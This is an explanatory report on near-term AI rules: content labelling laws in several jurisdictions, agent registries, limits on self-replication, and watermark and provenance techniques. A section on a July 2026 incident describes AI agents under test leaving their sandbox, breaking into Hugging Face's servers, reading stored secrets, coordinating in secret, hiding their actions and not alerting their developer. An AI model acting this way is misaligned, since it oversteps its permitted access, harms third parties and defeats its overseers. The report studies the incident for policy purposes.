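# Near-term government measures for AI safety: labelling, agent registration and limits on self-replication

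## What the three measures are and why governments turn to them

Labelling, agent registration and limits on self-replication are three narrow kinds of rule for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A labelling rule requires people to mark content that an AI system made. A registration rule requires them to register AI systems that act on their own. A limit on self-replication forbids AI systems to copy themselves to other machines without authorisation. An agency could start enforcing one of these rules within a year or two, whereas a law that covers many risks at once, such as the European Union's AI Act, takes years to negotiate and more years to apply.

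### The basic terms

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer loses that control once it is released.

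In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, were analysing an attack on their own systems. They sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then did the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid providers' filters. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, identifies misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.

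An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser, a payment account or a command line, to carry out tasks with little human direction, whereas a model alone only turns input into output. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), written when consumer agents were new and unreliable, gave groceries, restaurant reservations and flights as the typical errands. By June 2026, the list in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) also included social media and personal finance.

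A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that the two should be judged together, because a strong model in a poor harness can do badly on long tasks and be less dependable than a more modest model in a good one. The same model can answer homework questions in one product and hold a company's bank login in another, so a rule that refers only to "the model" misses much of what makes an agent risky. People drafting rules therefore also need a word for the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use. For example, a bank that rents a model to deal with its customers is a deployer, and it may well have chosen the agent's tools even though it didn't train the model.

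### What each rule would ask for

A labelling rule requires people to disclose that content came from an AI system, or that a customer is dealing with one. The disclosure can be a visible or audible label, or a machine-readable mark that only software detects. For example, someone who opens the chat window on a phone company's website would read, before typing anything, that an AI will answer.

A registration rule requires the people responsible for an agent to register it or themselves. The agent then carries an identifier that others can look up. When an agent books a flight, for example, the airline could check which company supplies the agent and which traveller it acts for.

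A limit on self-replication forbids an AI system from setting up a working copy of itself on another machine unless someone with the authority to do so has approved it. Defining exactly where copying begins is harder than it sounds. For example, if a shop rents a server for an agent that handles its invoices, the agent may work on that server but may not rent a second one and install itself there without approval. The law would bind the shop and the developer because a model cannot be fined.

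This report treats all three as near-term measures. A near-term measure meets four conditions: it imposes one narrow duty that a lawyer could state in a sentence, the duty falls on someone an official can identify, an existing agency can enforce it, and it can take effect within about two years. Labelling meets these conditions most easily, because the duty falls on the company that offers the image generator or chatbot, and consumer-protection agencies already police misleading statements. Registration meets them if the register is simple. The replication limit may not, since no existing agency is the obvious enforcer and an unauthorised copy may have no identifiable operator.

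That last difficulty is also the reason for treating the three measures together. Labels show what a machine made and registers show whom it acts for, but both depend on a person who controls the system. Someone has to build the mark into the product, apply for the identifier and answer complaints. If an AI system copies itself to a machine it has chosen, there may be no such person for the copy. The replication limit is meant to prevent this, so that the labelling and registration rules can still be enforced.

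This argument has a gap, because a person can also put a model out of reach by downloading open weights and running them at home, with no label or registration and without any self-replication. A limit on self-replication leaves this wider route open. How much the limit adds depends on how well AI systems can copy themselves, and on how much worse an uncontrolled copy is than a model run by a careless or malicious owner.

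### Where the ideas came from

Of the three measures, labelling has the longest history in law. In 2018 California passed a statute, in force from July 2019, that made it illegal to deceive a person in the state about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly disclosed the bot did not break this law. Later labelling rules are much broader and cover even content that deceives nobody.

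Agent identifiers came out of academic work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. One intended benefit was that governments could learn how many agents were operating in high-risk settings. Five months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, proposed attaching an ID to an individual instance of an AI system, even a single chat session. The ID would also lead to information about the system as a whole, just as an identifier for one Boeing 747 can lead to information about all Boeing 747s. The paper argued most confidently for IDs where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

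Two papers from January 2025 made the idea more practical for an agency to run. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguished identifiers that work only within one service from those that work anywhere on the internet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) connected identifiers with labelling, suggesting that an agent's ID could help to meet existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It also warned that an ID could help attackers to target specific agents and the people who use them, an objection that supporters of registers tend to leave out. By July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included "traceable identity" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

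The limit on self-replication comes from scientists' lists of things that AI systems should never do. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves recursively. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, went further, stating that AI systems should not have the ability to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. Their statement was a declaration of principle, with no agency to enforce it and no penalty for violating it.

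Governments turn to these measures partly because they know so little about the agents already in use. The AI Agent Index, a public database compiled by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, covered 67 agents when AI Frontiers described it in April 2025. Fewer than 20% of the developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported an external safety evaluation. These figures are old for this field. A register would routinely provide this kind of information, even before legislators settle the larger questions.

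Governments also fear acting too late. In *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers, worker displacement* (Belmore, 2026), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Congress had not acted on social media until the damage was done and might now "spend the next decade scrambling to catch up after the fact".

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems and had reduced the usual safeguards to do so. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model carried out most of it.

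By 11 July, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the connection the next day. OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had found the attack first and had already disclosed it.

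OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cited the company's technical report.

The scale became clear only in late August, after METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days reconstructing the agents' behaviour. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none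 did. The findings call for some caution because the investigators saw only part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or stated wrong conclusions with confidence.

Hugging Face first reported that the breach had affected a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said there was no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later reported more damage, saying the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and got into systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data. None of this improved the agents' test scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning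 shot", and in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing.

The incident gives some support to registration. For four days after the public disclosure, the victim could not say whose agents had attacked it, or even whether they ran on a commercial or an open-weight model. But a register helps only with agents that present their identifiers, and these were unreleased systems, many of which tried to hide what they had done. Labels would have made no difference. Neither company listed a model installing a copy of itself among the outcomes in its July statement, so the case for a replication limit has to rest on other evidence. The incident does establish the premise that all three measures share, which is that agents can act on other people's systems in ways that no human directed, and their own developer may be slow to notice.

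### The bills that followed

Several bills reached Congress in the weeks after the disclosure. The incident helped sponsors make their case and get attention, but some of the bills had been drafted before it became public. Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would register providers of consumer agents, on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, traces it to a discussion draft of 29 June. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything.

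Others came later. In August two House members proposed federal monitoring of AI systems that do AI research. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides complained in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that no federal agency had advance visibility into the July episode. The Stop Rogue AI Act, on security standards for agents, followed on 3 September. Its co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer told Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, that agents were loose in networks and that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so the bill imposes no duty on them and fails the first test of a near-term measure.

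The Kill Switch Act does much better on those tests. It mainly requires companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would enforce it, and the first rules would be due 90 days after enactment. Yet it might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that a reportable incident must occur outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the testing ended when the agents got out, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines red-teaming,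 a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define.

The same bill comes closer than the others to limiting self-replication, though it does not ban copying as such. If an AI system gained unauthorised access to its own weights outside testing, the bill would treat this as a loss of control, and the company would have 15 days to report it. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

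## Writing a labelling rule: who must mark what

Labelling gives a drafter more to copy from than agent registration or limits on self-replication. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026 and India's rules on synthetic media on 20 February 2026. Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. All five laws aim to let people find out when a machine made something, but they differ on almost everything else.

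Two further documents supplement the EU text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50 in about fifty pages of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out how a company can comply.

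### What triggers the duty

A drafter can attach a labelling duty to everything an AI system produces, only to fakes that people might believe, or to the moment when a person starts dealing with a machine. The EU does all three. Synthetic images, video, audio and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Deepfakes and some published texts must also carry a label that people can see or hear. An AI system that talks to people must tell them that it is an AI.

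Marking every output is easier than it sounds, because software can do it without assessing each one. The European Commission still had to exempt source code, single words, captions, icons and messages between agents that no person reads. An agent's clicks on a web page are also exempt, but a picture or report that it produces for a person must be marked.

China makes a similar division, requiring hidden metadata in every generated file and visible labels on the output of services likely to confuse the public, such as chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping and immersive scenes. South Korea requires companies to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI and to mark what it generates, with a plainer notice where sound or pictures are hard to tell from reality. California's rule does not cover text. India's rule is the narrowest of the five, covering only audio or visual material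 that looks authentic and shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for real.

If a labelling rule covers only realistic content, somebody has to decide what is realistic. Under the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, sound recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. Taken literally, "existing" would exclude a photorealistic picture of an invented woman. The European Commission reads the word more widely, so that a subject counts if it could plausibly exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is therefore not a deepfake, nor are mice arguing in a cheese maker's advertisement. The deployer's intentions don't matter. If children or elderly people are likely to see the content, the deployer has to consider whether it would fool them, not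 just an average viewer.

Reading the law to cover invented people suits its purpose, since a fraudster can do as much harm with an invented doctor as with a real one. But this reading strains the wording, so a company facing a fine over an invented person would have a reasonable argument in court that the law does not apply.

Article 50's rule on conversations is much broader than California's 2018 bot law. It covers any AI system that deals directly with people, even if no one means to deceive them, unless a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. A customer-service worker who reviews and sends replies drafted by AI doesn't have to disclose the AI's role, because the customer is dealing with the worker. But a company can't avoid the duty merely because a human could have stepped in.

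The European Commission asks for more disclosure from agents. An agent that makes a booking or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. If the supplier can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. This provides some of the information an agent register would. A hotel clerk, for example, learns whom the agent claims to represent, but has no official record to check the claim against.

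### Who bears the duty

The number of people an agency has to watch depends on whom the rule binds. The EU divides the duties between the "provider", the company that offers an AI system under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it. Providers build in the machine-readable marks and the chat notices, and deployers add the visible labels. Many providers trained the model themselves, but a firm that sells an image app built on someone else's model is also a provider. Both sets of duties apply to companies outside the EU if they offer their systems there or expect people there to see the output.

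The developer of a bare model has no duty under Article 50, though the European Commission encourages developers to mark at that level anyway. Open-source AI systems get no exemption, but someone who releases only a component, such as an open-weight model that isn't a working system by itself, falls outside the article. Marking then depends on whoever builds the model into a product, and a person running it at home may not bother. California addresses the same gap with an amendment, signed in October 2025, that covers websites offering model weights for download. From January 2027, these websites may not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures.

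The largest gap on the European side concerns private individuals. The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, so they don't have to label their deepfakes visibly. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The provider must still include a hidden mark, even in content made for personal use, so a platform may be able to detect what the poster didn't disclose. A deepfake is just as convincing when an amateur posts it, so an EU rule aimed at election deception would miss much of what it was meant to catch if it kept this exemption.

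In China, the generating service must add the marks, app stores must check that services comply, and users must declare any generated content they post. Platforms must label a file as generated if its metadata shows AI origin, as possibly generated if the metadata shows nothing but the user has declared it, and as suspected if they find only traces of generation. India also relies on platforms. Those with more than five million registered users must ask uploaders whether material is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a label.

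In the EU, a platform that only hosts other people's content has no duties under Article 50, although a separate law, the Digital Services Act, can lead the largest platforms to mark deepfakes to reduce risk. From January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to read provenance data and show it to users. South Korea puts its duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products built on it, so a film studio that uses somebody else's video generator counts as a user and does not have to label its films.

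A rule that one agency must enforce quickly is best applied first to providers, because a handful of companies supply most of the popular generators. But the marks they add can disappear before the content reaches its audience. Platforms are also few, and they see the content last, but they have to guess whether unmarked content is AI-generated. Deployers know what they made, but there are too many of them to inspect, so an agency would mostly act on complaints.

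### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

A visible label informs people who would never run a detector, while a machine-readable mark lets a platform's software check every upload. The European Commission does not accept one in place of the other. A deployer can't use a hidden mark as its disclosure, because viewers should not need a tool to learn what they are looking at.

For hidden marks, the code of practice generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, no single technique is currently enough to comply. Signatories also commit to terms of use that forbid people to strip metadata deliberately, notes IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body. The code treats short text differently. According to Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the drafting, the experts discussed a threshold with the main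 providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have reasons to sign. Authorities will judge signatories by whether they follow the code. Other companies must show by their own means that they comply, should compare their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers, but xAI, Midjourney and the large Chinese developers have not. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

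California requires a covered provider to embed a hidden mark with its name, the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier in images, video and audio. The provider must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. If the provider licenses its system to another company and learns that the company has disabled the hidden mark, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

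China requires both kinds of label for most realistic content and sets out the details in a national standard. For example, the characters in a picture's label must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. India's ministry proposed in October 2025 that a label should cover a tenth of the image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. A fixed size is easy to check but looks absurd on some content, and American courts have treated size requirements more harshly than any other part of labelling laws.

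### What is exempt

Nearly every phone camera now uses AI to process pictures, so a rule with no exemption for routine editing would cover most new photographs. The EU exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the material. The European Commission treats spellchecking, noise reduction, red-eye removal, face blurring and machine translation as exempt. It does not exempt summaries, face replacement, or the removal of a person from a photograph where this changes what the picture means. India similarly exempts good-faith editing, as well as routine documents and training materials.

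The EU relaxes its labelling rule for art and satire but doesn't fully exempt them. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, its maker can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary label applies if viewers might be unsure whether they are watching satire, and the European Commission treats a work that both informs and entertains as informative. South Korea has a comparable rule. California exempts products that offer only games, television, films or similar material that users didn't make themselves. China has no exemption for art or satire, but a user can ask the generating service for a copy without the visible label. The user then takes over the duty to label, and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

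For text, Article 50 requires a visible label only when someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, no label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission has tried to keep this exemption narrow. The reviewer has to check the facts, and a spellcheck or quick approval isn't enough. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The publication should also disclose who is responsible.

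This exemption seems sensible, because readers of a news article mostly need to know that someone will answer for its mistakes. But it covers only the deployer's label, so the generator's hidden mark may still be in the text. Oddly, an article that an editor has checked line by line can carry no label and still set off a detector.

Article 50 also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime, which would include an AI agent that police use undercover. A chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still disclose that it is an AI.

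### Penalties and the dates that now apply

The maximum EU fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. California's penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation, so one that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. That would be a significant sum for a start-up but might not be for a large developer. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China's measures contain no fines of their own and refer officials to other laws. In India, a platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost it far more than a fine.

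The EU briefly postponed part of Article 50. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The extension, which has now expired, did not cover new systems, chat notices or visible labels on deepfakes. The same law delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the labelling rules almost intact.

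Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. But text generated before that date can still need a label. If a company generated an article in July and published it in September without human review, the article needed one.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Kind of mark | Main exemptions | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Synthetic content; deepfakes; public-interest text; dealing with an AI | Providers and professional deployers | Machine-readable on content; visible or audible on deepfakes and some text | Routine editing; reviewed text; private deployers; lighter rule for art and satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
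| China's labelling measures | Generated content, with visible labels where confusion is likely | Generating services, app stores, platforms and users | Metadata and visible labels | Copy without visible label on request | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI-generated images, video and audio | Providers with over one million monthly users; later also platforms and makers of recording devices | Hidden mark compulsory; visible label at user's choice | Text; games, television and film not made by users | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026; platforms January 2027; devices January 2028 |
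| India's synthetic media rules | Realistic audio and visual content | Generating services and large platforms | Visible or audible label, plus metadata where feasible | Good-faith editing; routine documents | Loss of immunity for users' content | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use of generative AI; generated output; realistic fakes | AI businesses, but not their users | Advance notice and a mark on output | Lighter rule for art | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | 22 January 2026 |

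### An advertisement with an AI-generated presenter

Suppose a skincare company wants a video in which a woman who doesn't exist recommends its face cream. An advertising agency makes the video with a popular AI generator, and the company runs it on social media in Madrid, Shanghai and Los Angeles.

In Madrid, the generator's provider must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The video also needs a visible or audible label if the presenter is a deepfake. On the European Commission's reading she is, because she could plausibly exist and viewers would take her for a real person. The lighter rule for creative works probably doesn't apply, since one of the Commission's examples of content that doesn't qualify is a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product in a video devoted to showing what the product does.

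Who adds the label depends on which firm decided whether and how to use AI. If the company ordered an advertisement and left that decision to the agency, the agency is the deployer. If the company made the decision itself, the duty can fall on the company. A careful contract would settle this before the video is made. The label should appear at the start of the video, and again later if people are likely to join partway through.

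The advertisement would need no visible label if the presenter were a cartoon mouse, or if a human actor were filmed against an AI-generated bathroom and the cream looked as it does in real life. But if AI made the cream look better than the real product, the image of the cream could be a deepfake. Labelling it would not protect the company from the law on misleading advertising.

In Shanghai, the generating service would add a visible label and metadata by default. The agency could ask for a copy without the visible label if it accepted the duty to label it. Whoever uploaded the video would then have to declare that it was AI-generated, and the platform would have to check the metadata and show a notice. The presenter would almost certainly appear with a label, without anyone needing to discuss whether she "exists".

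In Los Angeles, the California act requires only the hidden mark, assuming the generator has more than a million monthly users. The agency can decline the visible label, and the act places no duty on the advertiser. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show provenance data if it is still in the file. Until then, a viewer could watch the advertisement without learning that the woman is synthetic. In New York, the same advertisement would need a conspicuous disclosure under a state law on synthetic performers in advertising, in force since June 2026. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

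### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the power of American governments to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A satirist who has to announce that a sketch is fake may lose the joke. A political speaker may not want to begin every message with a notice that could make the audience distrust it.

Governments have the most legal freedom to require labels in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information, so long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A note that a presenter is AI-generated fits that description well, so New York's law looks fairly safe, though a court could still block it if the notice had to be too large. In 2019 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states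 blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required a health warning to fill a fifth of certain soft-drink advertisements.

Labelling rules that cover political speech can fail in court, as a 2024 California law on deceptive election content did. The law allowed parody only with a label, in text as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, objected that the label would fill his whole screen. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of the law, leaving in force only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings. He struck the law down in August 2025.

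Supporters of labels reply that a statement about how someone made a video is factual and takes no side. This is a good argument for labelling advertisements but a weaker one for political messages, because American courts also distrust compelled statements of fact outside commerce. A better reply is to put the duty on the toolmaker instead of the speaker. California's AI Transparency Act requires the toolmaker to embed a hidden mark, which doesn't change how the message looks, and leaves the visible label to the speaker. The toolmaker could object that the state is altering its product's output. This objection is strongest for text, where a watermark slightly influences the choice of words. Uuk reports Bontcheva's answer that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold excludes.

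Anonymous speakers also worry that a mark showing where content came from could reveal who wrote it. The European Commission tells providers that marks should show how content was made, and that providers should not process information about its creator to mark it. Anthropic says its text watermark carries nothing that would identify a person, organisation or chat. China's metadata, by contrast, includes the name or code of the generating service and a reference number for the content. A service that keeps account records, or an official who demands them, could use that number to find the user.

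## How marks on AI content are made, detected and lost

Article 50 of the AI Act requires machine-readable marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It doesn't name a technique or set a minimum detection rate, so its effect depends largely on companies' engineering. Companies can put a watermark in the content, attach a signed record to the file, or keep a log or "fingerprint" of their output and compare suspicious content with it later.

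### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several words would do equally well. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark hides a pattern in hundreds of such choices.

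*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark text as a model generates it. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the model favouring particular words.

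The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. Someone writing without the key would hit the green list only by chance, so the expected number in T tokens is γT. The count varies around that number with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)), just as it would for T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. If the passage has s green tokens, the detector works out how many standard deviations s lies above the expected number:

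z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a passage when z was above 4. They calculated that about 3 in 100,000 human-written passages would exceed this threshold.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and, for simplicity, every word is one token. In 200 words a human writer would use about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the passage has 90, then z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5, and the detector flags it. A 40-word passage with the same 45% share of green words has 18, where chance would give 10. The standard deviation is 2.7, so z is only about 2.9 and the detector doesn't flag it. The model marked both passages equally strongly, but z grows with the square root of the length, and at this share a passage needs about 75 words for z to reach 4. Many product reviews, text messages and social media posts are shorter than that.

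Lowering the threshold would catch more short AI passages but wrongly flag more human writing. The formula underestimates these false alarms because it assumes that the count of green words follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for short texts. For the 40-word passage, the bell curve implies that about 1 human passage in 570 would score as high, but an exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 215. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found more false alarms in practice than the z-test predicts. An exact test is possible if the software assigns each word to the green list independently, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

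Watermarks are also harder to detect in text that gives the model little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Anthropic says that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and in most computer code, and may be undetectable when Claude only corrects someone's grammar. In one test of 200-token passages, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4%, and the ones they missed were typically text the model had memorised. A human writer who keeps using a phrase that happens to be green raises the count, which can cause a false positive, so a careful detector counts each repeated phrase once.

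Companies now use newer versions of the idea. Claude's watermark is a form of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It chooses words through a kind of tournament between candidates, whose results depend on the key and the preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows the digits can check afterwards whether the players used them. When Google tried the method on some Gemini users, it found no statistically significant difference between their ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. This weakens the objection that watermarks make the writing worse.

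OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The company's own figures, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), support that. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. The EU code of practice starts to require watermarks at 200 tokens, a length at which OpenAI's detector would miss about a fifth of psychology passages even if nobody had edited them.

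Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each company chose its own test texts, so these results don't show whose watermark is stronger, even though they look much better.

### Watermarks in images, sound and video

To watermark an image, some systems use one neural network to encode a message, usually a string of ones and zeros, in tiny changes to the pixels, and a second network to read it. Engineers compress, crop and blur the marked images during training so that the networks learn patterns that survive those edits. Other systems build the mark into the image generator itself. Audio and video watermarks work similarly, with changes to the sound or to a series of frames.

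Google DeepMind's SynthID has versions for images, video, audio and text. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) says Google designed it to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026.

A watermark can hold more information in an image than in text, because a photograph has millions of pixels and many of them can change slightly without anyone noticing. An image watermark can therefore carry an identifier that links to a fuller record, whereas a text watermark usually indicates only that a particular company's model was probably involved.

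### Signed provenance metadata

Files have long carried metadata, such as the camera settings stored with a photograph, but anyone can edit it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard that adds a digital signature to metadata. The standard grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The EU code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC notes that no other technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

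When an AI tool produces a picture, it can also write a record, called a manifest, of what made the picture and when. The tool calculates a hash, a short number that changes completely if the file changes at all, and adds it to the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key belonging to the company that made the tool. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the certificate that shows whose key it is. If someone has changed the picture or the manifest, the check fails.

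The record's precision also makes it fragile. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Text copied from a chat window has no file to attach a manifest to.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that validated provenance does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the provenance depends on trust in the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA's advocates for sometimes overstating what it delivers. The standard is designed to let software detect tampering with the manifest and certain parts of the file, but a signer can exclude other parts from the check, and changes there go undetected.

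### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the content, designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. The developer stores the code of everything it generates in a registry and checks later files against it. Fingerprinting doesn't have to alter the content, so there is nothing in the picture to remove. A log does the same job for text by storing the output itself or something derived from it. Under the EU code, fingerprints are more suitable for audio and visual content, logs are more suitable for text, and neither is sufficient alone, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ. An early draft required them where necessary, but the final version makes them optional, according to the law firm Freshfields.

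Fingerprints are hard to match reliably at scale. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) estimate that a registry of millions of items can tolerate at most one false match in ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, a search through ten million fingerprints would produce one wrong match on average. With the matching threshold set to meet that limit, the best method they tested recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%.

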